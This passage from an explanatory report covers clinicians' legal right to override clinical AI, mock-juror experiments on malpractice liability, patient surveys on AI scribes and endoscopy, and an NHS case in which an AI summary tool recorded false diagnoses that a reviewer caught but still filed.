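Some nurses have won protection through union contracts, which apply only at the hospitals they cover. On 21 February 2026, after a 41-day strike, nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian approved a contract under which a nurse's clinical judgement can supersede advice from AI. They can also raise concerns about AI without fear of repercussions, according to The Lamp. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals had approved a similar contract the week before, Good Morning America reports. Nurses at the University of California ratified a contract with technology protections in November 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*).

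California came close to a wider protection with the State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), which would have required health facilities to tell staff that they may override decision-support software when their judgement or the standard of care calls for it. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would also have barred employers from punishing workers for overriding the software or for complying with it. A company whose tool harmed a patient could not have escaped liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. This last provision addresses the objection that human oversight shifts responsibility from developers to clinicians.

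Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. The objection has some force, because deciding whether a hospital punished a nurse unfairly may require deciding whether the override was reasonable. The veto message did not mention the liability provision.

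Newsom signed a different bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. A nurse punished for an override might be able to rely on this duty, but AB 2575 would have addressed the punishment directly. Another new law, announced in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. It could help a clinician whom monitoring software flags for overriding AI too often, though a manager could still review the case and impose the same penalty.

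Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), in October 2025. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would ban retaliation, require training and restrict the sharing of override data that identifies individual clinicians. The last provision could ease the pressure that monitoring puts on clinicians to accept doubtful outputs. LegiScan's *US SB2997* lists no action on the bill since its introduction, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

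### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A law against retaliation limits what an employer can do, but a patient can still sue. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In every version of one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, but the role of AI varied.

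| What jurors read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors therefore blamed the radiologist more for rejecting the AI's correct finding than for agreeing with its wrong all-clear. The six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be chance if the groups were of similar size. Agreeing with a mistaken tool may give a doctor little legal protection, and an already weak defense becomes considerably weaker if the doctor disagreed with a correct one.

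When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI gets everything right. A hospital that records a tool's local error rates would therefore have evidence to show a jury as well as useful information for its radiologists.

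Bernstein's team later tested whether a radiologist's workflow affected how people judged the radiologist, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The team gave 282 people a similar case in which AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist still found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the flag. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

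Reading the scan first gave the radiologist an independent opinion and some legal protection, but it required a second reading, and more than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

AI may also recommend a treatment that differs from usual care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians with an invented case in which a chemotherapy dose had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. The dose was either standard or unusual, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants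 rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
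| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it had the largest effect when the dose was unusual, raising the rating by about 0.8 points. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was rated about the same as one who followed its advice to give an unusual dose. Usual care therefore seems to protect a doctor less once a tool has recommended something else. The US results replicate an earlier American experiment, reported in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

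These effects are modest. Every average rating is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally found even the least popular decision reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues treated two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller difference. They excluded nearly half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing.

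Participants in all these experiments read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But radiologists who hear about the results may still act on them. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects some radiologists to order extra scans rather than disagree with the AI, which leaves patients with the anxiety and cost.

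No interface can remove this kind of friction. A screen can make "reject" as quick as "accept", but if a doctor rejects a warning that turns out to be right, the patient's lawyer can still point to it. The experiments leave out the opposite mistake, in which a doctor follows a false alarm and the patient has an unnecessary biopsy. Until somebody tests that case, it is unclear how far the law favours agreeing with AI in general and how far it just punishes missed diagnoses.

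### What patients want

Patients seem to want a doctor to be in charge even when they welcome AI. *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,237 people across six continents in mid-2023. About 76% supported using AI to help analyse endoscopy images, and 92.3% agreed that the physician should always remain responsible for the decision.

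The 92.3% figure comes from a question about responsibility, although Ahmad and colleagues describe it as support for oversight by the endoscopist. A respondent could agree that the endoscopist is responsible and have no opinion on whether the doctor should check every image. The respondents came from an online research panel, only a quarter were or had been gastroenterology patients, and about half were 30 or younger. The sample is less of a concern because patients and non-patients gave similar answers on the main questions.

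The survey also asked who should be liable if an endoscopist using AI makes a medical error. Ahmad and colleagues asked 476 endoscopists the same question.

| Who should be liable | Public and patients | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Hospital | 31.6% | 7.8% |
| AI manufacturer | 18.0% | 22.2% |

Endoscopists were more willing than the public to take the blame themselves and far less likely to blame the hospital. That is surprising, because the hospital chooses the tool and sets the time for using it. Although the endoscopists accepted responsibility in principle, 47% of them worried about liability for errors involving AI.

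In England, people have more direct experience of note-writing tools, often called AI scribes. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England began researching them after patients complained of errors in their records, according to its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Eight in ten wanted the right to consent before a clinician uses a scribe, according to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*. Current NHS guidance only requires services to make patients aware of the tool.

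Some patients want to help check AI-written notes. At the University of Oxford's *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice*, many participants wanted to review or sign off these notes, which they trusted less than notes written by a GP. Others wanted to see what the GP had changed in the AI's draft. Patients are well placed to notice a recorded symptom they never had, but less able to spot a wrong dose. Those who read poorly or are very ill may be unable to check their notes. Reviewing notes with patients could also create more work for the practice.

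Doctors remain responsible for the notes. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes, tells its members that they must make sure notes from transcription software are accurate and omit nothing relevant. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025), one of the society's advisers, shares the concern in the *JAMA* viewpoint that human reviewers may eventually introduce errors into a reliable system, but considers clinicians essential for now.

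### A false diagnosis that a reviewer noticed

An incident in London shows how a false diagnosis can get through even after a reviewer has found it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, examined the records of a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, drafted a summary for his GP practice. The summary omitted the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain, probably from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes. It also listed drugs and doses he had never taken, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City."

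The practice required a person to review every document before filing it. According to Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, a staff member who summarises records spotted the mistake and began correcting it. The summariser was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

The man later received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. He assumed it was an administrative error. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, the nurse asked about his diabetes. They looked at his record together and found the AI-written summary. He then requested his full records and traced the diagnosis to Annie.

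Noble called the incident a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Neither description covers the design of the software, which should have made it difficult to file the original draft by accident once the summariser had started correcting it. The software could have locked the original at the first edit, or prompted the summariser to confirm which version to save. An automatic check against a list of real hospitals would also have caught "Health Hospital" before anyone read the summary.

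In a laboratory experiment, the summariser would have counted as a success for noticing the error. A hospital that measures its reviewers' catch rate should therefore also check what ends up in the record.

The invitation did little harm, but the false record could have done much more if the man had arrived unconscious at an emergency department. The false record came to light because he was young, well and able to question it. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) includes a separate complaint from a patient who said that a GP had not seen information the patient had entered into Anima's triage system, and that things were missed as a result. The two complaints involve different functions, so they are not evidence of a common fault.

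### Where these accounts conflict with measured behaviour

Hart's story suggests that clinicians should override AI more readily, but the trial at Penda's clinics in Kenya suggests they should do so less readily. Experts there judged most of the red alerts justified, yet clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of them. This difference may be partly because refusing was easier at Penda, where a clinician could acknowledge a red alert and carry on, whereas Hart had to defy a colleague and a protocol. News reports also over-represent overrides that turned out well, because a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert has little reason to tell a journalist and may never learn of the mistake.

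Users' reports of errors have a similar weakness, because people can report only the mistakes they notice. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025 and found that 141 were using AI scribes. Of these, 32% saw errors often or always, although 55% rated the notes as better than their usual ones. Users' confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, since the physicians in the Baltimore–Washington simulation mostly trusted the drafts whose errors they missed. The GPs may have caught a larger share of errors than those physicians did, because they had heard the consultations themselves, but the true error rate is probably still higher than the one they see.

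A single incident cannot establish a rate either. Nobody has published how many summaries the London practice filed correctly, so the false diagnosis could be one in a hundred summaries or one in a million. The case does show that a reviewer can find an error and still file it.

Interviews can also identify outputs that a clinician doubted but accepted anyway, which look the same in the log as outputs the clinician checked and agreed with. A hospital could pick a few accepted and rejected outputs each week and ask the clinician, within a day or two, whether they had doubts, whose permission they needed, and what they expected to happen if they were wrong. Independent reviewers could then judge the same outputs. The hospital would need to promise clinicians that nobody would use their answers to discipline them, because otherwise those who had approved something against their own judgement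 would be the least likely to admit it.
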